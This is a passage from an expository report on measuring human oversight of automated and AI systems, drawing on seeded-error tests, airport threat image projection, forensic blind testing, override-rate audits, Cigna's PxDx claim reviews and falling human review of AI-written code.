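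Showing people the AI's uncertainty has been tested less than its popularity would suggest. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to the AI's errors and recommended using confidence measurements in the decision, but it did not test whether they would help. In a related test, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and, in one condition, showed them the AI's two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5 points, which could have been chance, on questions it had got wrong.

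A simple warning that an AI can make mistakes may help people notice them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 per cent of those who had not. But someone who remembers noticing a few mistakes may have missed many more, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

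*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which most of the AI's advice was wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewarding accuracy led them to rely on the AI less and override it more. But because most of the advice was wrong, they could have improved their results just by becoming suspicious of all of it. A caseworker whose system is usually right would need to become more selective about which advice to override.

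### What experiments can prove for a legal duty

Experiments are best at showing what caused a difference. Because chance decided whether a Greek teacher saw "AI" or "colleague" on the mark, the extra gap is explained by the label rather than by differences between the teachers. A regulator could ask for the same kind of evidence from a supplier who claims that a new screen or training course improves oversight. The supplier would randomly assign reviewers to the old or new version, give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, and report each group's detection and false alarm rates. This would show whether an explanation panel, for example, merely made people agree with the system more often.

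Laboratory detection rates are much harder to use as forecasts of what an agency's staff will achieve. In every experiment in the table, at least 23 per cent of the outputs were wrong. Few agencies would knowingly use a system with that error rate, and the prevalence effect suggests that detection rates would be lower with a more accurate one. Experiments are also short. The doctors classified 40 recordings and could take a break halfway, whereas a caseworker may review files every day for years, with a queue waiting.

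Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. The teachers' answers affected no real student, and their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey. People may check more carefully when a mistake could injure someone. They may also check more carefully but still let the output stand because, like the Polish clerks, they fear getting into trouble.

An agency also can't tell from averages whether a particular office is safe. Each programmer encountered only two silent defects, far too few to measure one person's detection rate. The aneurysm study suggests that an office of newcomers could perform very differently from an office of veterans using the same software. Results from elsewhere can help an agency choose a design, but it still has to measure its own staff.

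Some experiments avoid several of these problems by studying ordinary staff making real decisions at work. In *A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025), social workers decided which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. Workers saw a computer-generated risk score for each child in one group, and followed almost the same procedure without scores for the other. The trial could measure how the scores affected both the workers' decisions and what happened to the children. But the researchers did not plant errors in the scores, so the trial could not measure how many wrong scores the workers caught.

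## Testing overseers with seeded errors during real work

To fill the gap left by the child protection trial, an organisation can add known errors to its staff's ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than 20 years, and their records show many of the method's strengths and limits.

### How to seed an error

Take a benefits office where software recommends a monthly payment and an official approves or changes it. To test its officials, the office would go through six steps:

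1. Choose the types of error. Appeals and audits are good sources because they expose mistakes the software has really made, such as counting the same income twice.
2. Build realistic cases. The tester could copy a closed file, change the personal details and attach a wrong recommendation. The file must contain the evidence a careful official would need to notice the mistake.
3. Insert the cases into the ordinary queue at random and at a set rate, for example one file in 50.
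4. Record whether the official approves, changes or refers the recommendation, and how long this takes.
5. Reveal the test and withdraw the case before any money or letter goes out.
6. Score the responses, tell the official the result, and use the misses to plan training or improve the software's display.

If the office seeds only wrong recommendations, it learns how often officials catch errors but not how often they change correct recommendations. To estimate this false alarm rate, it could also seed correct recommendations, or recheck a sample of the ordinary ones that officials changed.

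The tester should seed both errors of commission, such as a bleed marked on a head scan that shows none, and errors of omission, such as a bleed left unmarked.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which answers are correct. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion column, gives the hypothetical example of a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules in it are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. If the tester had labelled that answer correct, the second reviewer's objection would count as a false alarm.

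### Threat Image Projection

Threat Image Projection (TIP) is software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added item; otherwise, staff inspect the real bag. If the screener doesn't respond to a fictional threat, a message eventually reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

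Airports usually project threats onto 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Some systems instead show a prepared image of a whole bag with a threat inside. This works only where screeners cannot see the real bags, as with checked luggage, because otherwise they would notice that the image didn't match.

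The European Commission's (2015) EU aviation security rules require a TIP system to give no sign that a test image is coming, identify each screener and keep the results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. Airports may use TIP instead of six hours of classroom or computer training every six months, but only with a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. X-ray operators must renew their certification at least every three years, and the renewal includes an evaluation of their performance at work. The Commission has since revisited the rules on training and recertification.

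These provisions set standards for TIP without ordering every airport to install it, but many countries make it compulsory, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, the contractor that has supported the British programme for over 20 years.

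In 2003, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not yet using TIP but planned to switch it on, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By 2016, according to the GAO's *Aviation Security*, airport security directors had to review TIP results every month and send any screener who scored below a secret target to remedial training. The TSA also used the results to replace images that nearly everyone spotted and reassess those that screeners often missed.

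Nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no TIP results to the TSA in the 2013 financial year. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so TIP stayed off for long periods. Others had old machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff did not submit them by hand. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. GAO recommended that the TSA make airports submit complete results, and the TSA agreed. A rule that requires seeding will therefore produce little evidence unless somebody checks that the software is running and the results arrive.

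### Whether TIP scores reflect real ability

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million TIP images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. Some screeners got easier images by luck, so the researchers first estimated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between screeners. Reliability runs from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck).

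A longer test is more reliable, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r and the tester makes it k times as long, then:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year of data, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, good enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images. For scores with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

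The number of images needed rose as screeners improved, because once most of them caught around 90 per cent of the images, their scores bunched together and it became harder to identify the best screeners. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82 per cent of screeners had not seen that many. An official in the benefits office who handled 50 files a day, with errors seeded at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, would need about 148 working days to see 214 seeded errors. The number needed would differ in an office, but a manager who disciplined staff based on one month's results would probably punish some of them for bad luck.

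The researchers then compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores also found more of the real items. Each additional standard deviation in TIP score raised the odds of finding an item by almost half. If an average screener finds 79 per cent of the items, the overall rate, one who scores a standard deviation higher would find about 85 per cent.

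Screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones, so the TIP score overstates how many real threats they would catch. It is more useful for comparing screeners or following a team over time. The evidence is also less consistent than the results from this one airport. Buser and colleagues discuss a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues, which found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

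The airport's TIP data also lacked a usable false alarm rate. The system counted how often screeners rejected bags with no fictional threat, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Screeners could therefore score higher because they were more willing to reject bags, rather than because they were better at telling threats from harmless items. Prepared images of whole bags could solve this, because the tester can include some that are known to be harmless.

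### Whether seeding keeps people alert

Airports use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags, partly to keep screeners alert. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are more likely to miss targets that are rare (the prevalence effect). The fictional threats make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback, which ordinary work rarely provides.

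It is harder to show that TIP improves the detection of real threats. TIP scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but experience, training, better recruitment or familiarity with the images could explain the rise. The study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without TIP.

The scores are better established as a way of noticing when attention slips. People's performance on long monitoring tasks often falls within half an hour, and CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of TIP data in which screeners' detection declined after ten minutes when their workload was high. A supervisor can use such data to see which shifts need more breaks. An agency that seeded errors in case files could look for a similar decline in the last hour of the day or the week before a deadline.

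### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a real weapon or a dummy bomb past the checkpoint. Covert tests cover parts of the process that TIP cannot, including the metal detector, the bag search and the pat-down.

Some published results are very poor. In 2015, officials briefed on a government inspector's report told ABC News that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that a source familiar with a new classified report, when asked whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, said that was "in the ballpark".

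The European screeners missed only 21 per cent of the items in their covert tests, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The European analysis included only tests of X-ray inspection. The American testers tried to get past the whole system, so a failure could be the fault of the equipment or the procedures as well as the screener. The American reports are also secret, so nobody outside government can check how hard the tests were.

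Results also depend on who runs the tests, and an agency that lets local managers test their own staff should expect inflated scores. In a separate TSA programme, local officials carried out roughly 6,500 covert tests a year across the country. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding people unknown to the screeners to play the passengers, and some relied on employees of other government bodies. The gap later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to closer contact with the officials responsible for local testing.

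Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. A later GAO report, also called *Aviation Security*, concluded that the TSA had improved its covert testing but still needed to address vulnerabilities.

Covert tests are too expensive to run often. The European screeners in the comparison averaged 2.5 covert tests each over four years, compared with more than 1,000 TIP images in the months around those tests. An airport can use TIP to measure individual screeners and covert tests to check whether TIP scores overstate how well screeners detect threats. A benefits office could do the same by seeding files every week and occasionally having an outside tester submit a complete false application.

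### Test cases in medicine, forensics and data work

The readers who examine mammograms for the UK's breast screening programme take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they report on sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes, outside their clinical work. In *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme* (2023), Chen, Taib and colleagues examined the results of 552 readers on two of these sets. On average, readers caught 90 per cent of the cancers and correctly cleared 76 per cent of the breasts without cancer.

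Because everyone sees the same cases, the scheme can compare readers fairly and give each a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which TIP usually cannot. But readers know they are taking a test, and cancers are far more common in the sets than in the clinic. The hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that these readers may miss considerably more in normal work.

The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas tests its analysts without their knowledge by having its quality staff prepare mock evidence and submit it as though it came from the police. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018 in fields including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. A laboratory can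 therefore keep most tests secret, at least when it has staff outside the analytical teams to prepare them.

The fingerprint results show why testers should report each kind of error separately. In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) studied 144 blind cases containing 376 prints. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they did make other types of error. A single accuracy figure would not have shown whether the errors could send police to an innocent person or leave a guilty one unidentified.

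Companies that pay people to label data online use a cheaper version. They mix items with known answers into the work and stop using workers who get too many wrong. The method suits simple questions with one clearly right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Content moderation often involves judgement about context, so the company would first have to settle disputes like the one over the chatbot's missing deadline.

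A missed error can be hard to interpret, as tests with errors planted in scientific papers show. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a 2008 study in which 607 peer reviewers assessed papers on clinical trials without knowing that the researchers had added methodological errors. The reviewers reported 27 per cent of the errors. In a new preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust gave the same task to 15 AI models, and the best found 96 per cent.

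The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers because nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah pointed out that an AI model keeps checking. An overseer who rejects a benefit recommendation because the income is wrong may similarly never reach a second error on the next page. The tester should therefore plant one error per case, or count the case as caught if the overseer rejects it for any valid reason.

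### Seeding errors in AI outputs

Public accounts of organisations that seed errors into the live AI outputs their staff review are hard to find. The nearest examples from 2025 and 2026 are experiments, such as *EduPanel*, and the recommendations by Spain's AESIA and the EDPS. In an opinion column in Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India recommends libraries of cases with seeded errors, but for practice rather than for testing people at work.

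Airport results don't transfer directly to this kind of work. The machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automated explosive detection, so screeners searched the images themselves. A benefits official starts with the software's recommendation, and automation bias may lead her to overlook double-counted income that she would have noticed in a file without one. A seeded case that tests her as an overseer must include a wrong recommendation from the software, along with the explanation and confidence score that normally accompany it.

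AI outputs are in one respect easier to seed with errors than baggage or fingerprints, because a tester can alter a digital output without preparing physical evidence. Inventing an applicant is harder. If officials normally check tax and address records, the invented person must appear in them too, or the officials will see at once that the file is a test. The tester can instead attach a wrong recommendation to a real application and hold the decision until the test is over, but this makes a real person wait for the result.

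### Practical objections

Seeded cases may look artificial, so a good score may only mean that staff can spot fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked screeners to rate threat image projection (TIP) images, and about a third appeared to contain visual faults or unrealistic scenarios. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then measured how much such faults helped screeners. They gave 83 screeners a simulated task using 600 TIP images, each appearing both with and without its threat.

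Some threats seemed to pass through another object, like a bomb embedded in the heel of a shoe, but this made no detectable difference to how often screeners found them. Others lay at an odd angle to everything around them, and screeners found these more easily. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

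Easy backgrounds had a much larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images of simple bags and loose items in trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. They suggest projecting more threats onto complicated bags, which a smuggler would presumably choose. This would also reduce visual faults, which affected 24 per cent of all images but 6 per cent of the more complex ones. The equivalent in a benefits office would be to put fewer seeded errors in short, tidy files. The estimates come from one airport's images and depend on a statistical model, so they may not hold for newer machines with three-dimensional images.

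Even a realistic case stops working as a test once staff remember it. The European airport had two image libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing some 250 objects from four angles. An average screener saw 345 test images every six months, so even if the libraries had no objects in common, she would have seen each object more than once a year on average. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images annually, which may have been too few. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more images as the average score approaches 90 per cent, beginning with the easiest.

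Staff can also work together to identify seeded files. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed how online workers could identify known-answer questions by sharing information, because these questions come up more often than ordinary ones. An agency should use each seeded file only a few times and, as in Houston, record how many of the files staff recognise. If staff often recognise them, the agency should discard the scores.

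Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because the prevalence effect weakens when errors are more common. If the agency seeds errors for a fortnight and then stops, the detection rate from that fortnight will overstate how many errors the official catches during the rest of the year. If the agency never stops, she always works with the higher error rate, and her extra vigilance should help her catch the software's real errors too. Permanent seeding therefore protects better and measures detection more fairly than an occasional campaign.

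Seeding errors may lead to more false alarms. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that the machine projected no threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, in an office, a message saying "this was not a test" should never suggest that the system's recommendation was right.

### Harm, trust and unknown errors

A seeded error that an overseer misses must never cause a real mistake. Threat Image Projection (TIP) is safe because the bomb exists only on the screen, and the screener looks at the bag again after the image disappears. An office can get similar protection by using invented applicants and a computer lock that prevents payment on seeded files. The office needs to test the lock before it tests the officials. Attaching a wrong recommendation to a real application is riskier, and testers should do it only when a short delay would not hurt the applicant.

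Some systems act too fast for errors to be seeded safely during real work. For example, nobody could responsibly make a car steer towards a barrier on a public road to see whether the driver reacts. That test should be done in a simulator or on a closed track, even though drivers may behave differently there.

Secret tests can also damage trust between staff and managers, particularly when pay or jobs depend on the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Employment law may restrict such schemes. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that national courts had failed to establish whether an employer had warned a worker in advance that it would monitor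 his messages.

Employers can meet much of this objection by keeping only the timing secret. The European screeners knew that TIP monitored their performance, and the scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. A benefits office could announce that it seeds errors, explain who will see the scores, and agree with staff representatives on what happens when someone misses one. The safest use of early results is to find out what training or time people need, as the column in Business Today recommends for data on how often reviewers intervene. Consequences for individuals should wait until there are enough trials to distinguish ability from luck.

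The hardest objection to answer is that testers can seed only errors somebody has already thought of. Suppose a software update causes the benefits system to misread a new type of pension statement. Officials who have practised on double-counted income may keep scoring 95 per cent on the seeded files while missing every pension error. Testers can reduce this problem by adding each newly discovered error to the library and by hiring outsiders to invent failures the designers did not foresee. They can also recheck a random sample of ordinary decisions, which is the only one of these methods that might reveal an error nobody imagined.

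## What records of deployed oversight show

Rechecking ordinary decisions is expensive, so most organisations will look first at the records they already hold. Case-management software often logs what the system recommended, what the overseer decided and how long the file was open. Appeals and later events sometimes reveal which decisions were wrong. Unlike most experiments, these records cover decisions with real consequences, often over several years, but they identify an error only if somebody noticed it.

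### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of outputs that the overseer rejects or changes. It depends on three other figures:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

As with the refusal rates in Poland, the override rate alone is not enough to work out the other three. The table describes two imaginary offices that each review 1,000 outputs and override 40 of them.

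| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 18 (90%) | 24 (12%) |
| Errors missed | 2 | 176 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 22 | 16 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 45% | 60% |

Office A has a good system and attentive staff, while office B has a poor system and staff who miss most of its errors. An auditor who checked only the overrides would prefer office B, because more of its overrides were right.

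The auditor has to recheck some of the outputs that staff accepted to tell the offices apart. A random sample of 200 from each office would contain about 37 errors in office B and probably none in office A. Whoever rechecks them should not see the system's recommendation.

The auditor could also check whether overrides increase when the system gets worse. If a faulty update doubles the number of errors but overrides barely increase, staff are probably missing most of the new errors.

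### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

A fault of this kind let researchers study the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced its risk tool in August 2016. Green cites this study as evidence that oversight can work.

Hotline staff decide whether to investigate each call. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If it predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

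For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately showing staff false scores for children who might be in danger.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those given that label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels and less than 34 per cent of the correct ones.

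Staff were better at spotting errors when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, which suggests that the staff had picked up on real problems. When the score was too high, there was little sign that staff noticed unless the score was in the top range.

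De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original records, which still had the correct information, helped staff. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether people hired later would do as well, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is a reason to doubt it.

The study cannot fully separate noticing a wrong score from paying little attention to scores, because staff who judged a call mainly on what the caller said would also seem to correct the tool's errors. Staff did not ignore the tool altogether, since after its launch they investigated 71 per cent of the calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58 per cent. The study also defines an "error" as a departure from the score that the model should have produced, so it would count that score as correct even if it was wrong about the family.

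### Judges with other aims

A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, because people override systems for reasons unrelated to error. In 2002 Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. For roughly the quarter of offenders with the lowest predicted risk of another felony conviction, the system recommended an alternative to jail or prison, or in some cases a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation less than half the time.

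Defendants whose scores just qualified them as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off. Since people on either side of a cut-off are otherwise very similar, the recommendation itself probably caused the difference.

But the researchers found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who had higher risk scores, because courts have traditionally treated youth as grounds for a lighter sentence. An auditor who scored the judges' decisions by reoffending would count some of this leniency as mistakes, even if the judge understood and accepted the risk. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

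An auditor needs to know why an overseer departed from a recommendation to tell whether the overseer caught an error or disagreed about aims. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the state's guidelines, so a judge who ignored the low-risk recommendation could impose the ordinary guideline sentence without explaining why.

Court records were more useful for finding patterns across many cases. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over the years, which a short trial of the tool would have missed.

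### Police checking facial recognition matches

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Software compared camera images of passers-by with a watchlist, and when it reported a match, officers compared the two pictures before deciding whether to stop the person. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six of the ten deployments, which researchers observed from the control room and the street.

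The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and 8 were right.

These figures give an upper limit for the detection rate. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of the 30 known errors, or 53 per cent. The true rate may be lower, and the false alarm rate is unknown, because nobody checked the identity of the people whose matches officers rejected. At least one rejection was a mistake. The control room dismissed a match, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the match was correct.

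The overall figures also don't show how officers' decisions changed over time. Officers accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong, and did not reject one until midway through the third observed deployment. They then rejected 16 of the remaining 35. At an early briefing, an officer had described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, and such claims became less common later. But the locations and watchlist size changed too, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain.

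By being present, the researchers learned details that a log of stops would not have included. In the last deployment, street teams received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and on at least five occasions they decided to stop someone themselves. Three of those matches were wrong, and the control room had already rejected them. In a log of stops alone, these three would have looked like errors that nobody caught. An organisation with several stages of review therefore needs to record each stage separately.

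### Review times and appeals at Cigna

Review times can show that a careful check was impossible. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses to compare a patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment a doctor has billed for. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

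At that average, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. If they had spent those hours reading files properly, at five minutes each, they could have read only 1,200, or 0.4 per cent of the claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It said the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. According to Cigna, PxDx automatically approves 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all the company's claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's Payer Issues, also reports the company's claim that a physician individually reviews each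 mismatch and receives no more than 50 at a time.

Both accounts therefore include batches of up to 50, and the dispute is over whether the doctor looks at each claim. The approval rate cannot settle this, because Cigna pays approved claims without involving a doctor, but a log of which patient files the doctors opened could. Whether PxDx is AI makes little difference to whether its human reviewers catch errors.

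At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could not have been an effective safeguard against errors in Cigna's list or the codes. But that speed does not prove that many of the denials were wrong, because most could have been right without review if the list was medically sound and the codes were accurate.

A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review than a very short one is of cursory review, because someone may leave a file open during lunch. An organisation that sets a minimum review time may only teach staff to wait before clicking.

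Appeals provide some evidence of wrong denials, but only from people who complain. Cigna expected just 5 per cent of people to appeal PxDx denials. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna used PxDx to deny his claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Appeals leave the share of wrong refusals very uncertain, as figures from another part of Cigna's business show. ProPublica reported a congressional committee chair's statement that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Of every 100 refusals, about 16 were overturned on appeal, 4 were upheld and 80 were never appealed. If the appeal decisions were all correct, the share of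 wrong refusals could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 96 per cent, if every one was wrong. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true figure is unlikely to be near the top of that range. Appeals also miss errors in the patient's favour, since patients have no reason to appeal against a payment they should not have received.

### Software review as AI writes more of the code

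Software companies keep unusually complete records of review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before the change is merged into the main code. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert (undo) it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

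Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human review became less common and less thorough:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
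| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. They reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts should have risen if the company had begun shipping much more code that visibly broke its product.

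Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate measures how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. Reverts depend on somebody finding the defect after the merge, which may happen less often when fewer people have read the code.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious defect. At first, reviewers catch 30, and developers later discover and revert 10 of the 20 that get through. A year later, reviewers catch only 10, so 40 get through, but developers again discover and revert 10. The revert rate is about 1 per cent in both years, even though the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent and the number of undiscovered defects has risen from 10 to 30.

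The rates may also have stayed flat because AI wrote better code or because the automated reviewers caught what people missed. Either would be good for the company without showing that its human reviewers were catching errors. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

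Review speed is just as hard to interpret. At this company, AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable changes, perhaps because reviewers took more care or had a longer queue. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, and suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower and easier to check. Pull requests from four of the five agents also attracted more comments on average.

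Records from elsewhere suggest that thin review extends beyond one company. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest. An organisation that tested its reviewers only in 2024 would therefore have had out-of-date evidence by 2026.

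Some oversight also happens before there is anything to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers who use AI agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits on the agent before starting, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. A log of final reviews would include only the last of these, so a fall in review comments may overstate the fall in oversight.

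But some interviewees also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Logs would record their approval as human review even though they had relied on the tests. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 39 per cent of the defects that automatic checks had missed. The interviews covered a small group of heavy users, so they can't show how common either habit is.

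### Errors that nobody discovered

An organisation can estimate how many errors are missing from its records by having a second person review the same cases independently. Suppose the overseers caught 40 errors in a batch of files. A second reviewer, who doesn't know which ones they caught, finds 30 errors, including 20 of the same ones. Since the overseers caught 20 of the 30 errors she found, their detection rate is probably about 67 per cent. The batch would then contain around 60 errors, including about ten that neither of them found.

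The estimate assumes the two reviews are unrelated. If some errors are hard for anyone to see, both reviewers will tend to miss them, and the estimated detection rate will be too high. The problem is worst when the mistake lies in information that both reviewers take for granted. During one of the London deployments, the software correctly matched a passer-by to the watchlist, and police stopped the person, who was no longer wanted because the criminal justice system had already dealt with the case. The trial's figures include this as a correct match. A second officer comparing the same two photographs would have agreed with the first, because the mistake was in the watchlist.

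## Evidence from the road on drivers who supervise automation

Missed errors are easier to notice on the road, and two US agencies have investigated crashes to find out whether drivers were supervising partial automation as they were supposed to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. Both found drivers who did nothing before a crash even though the car's attention check had detected no problem.

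### Steering-wheel torque as a stand-in for attention

A torque sensor measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. If it detects nothing for a while, which suggests that the driver has let go, the car gives a warning. Tesla's cars use such sensors, as NBC Connecticut explains. Ford's partial automation also uses them in the mode that requires hands on the wheel, and gives the first warning after 15 seconds.

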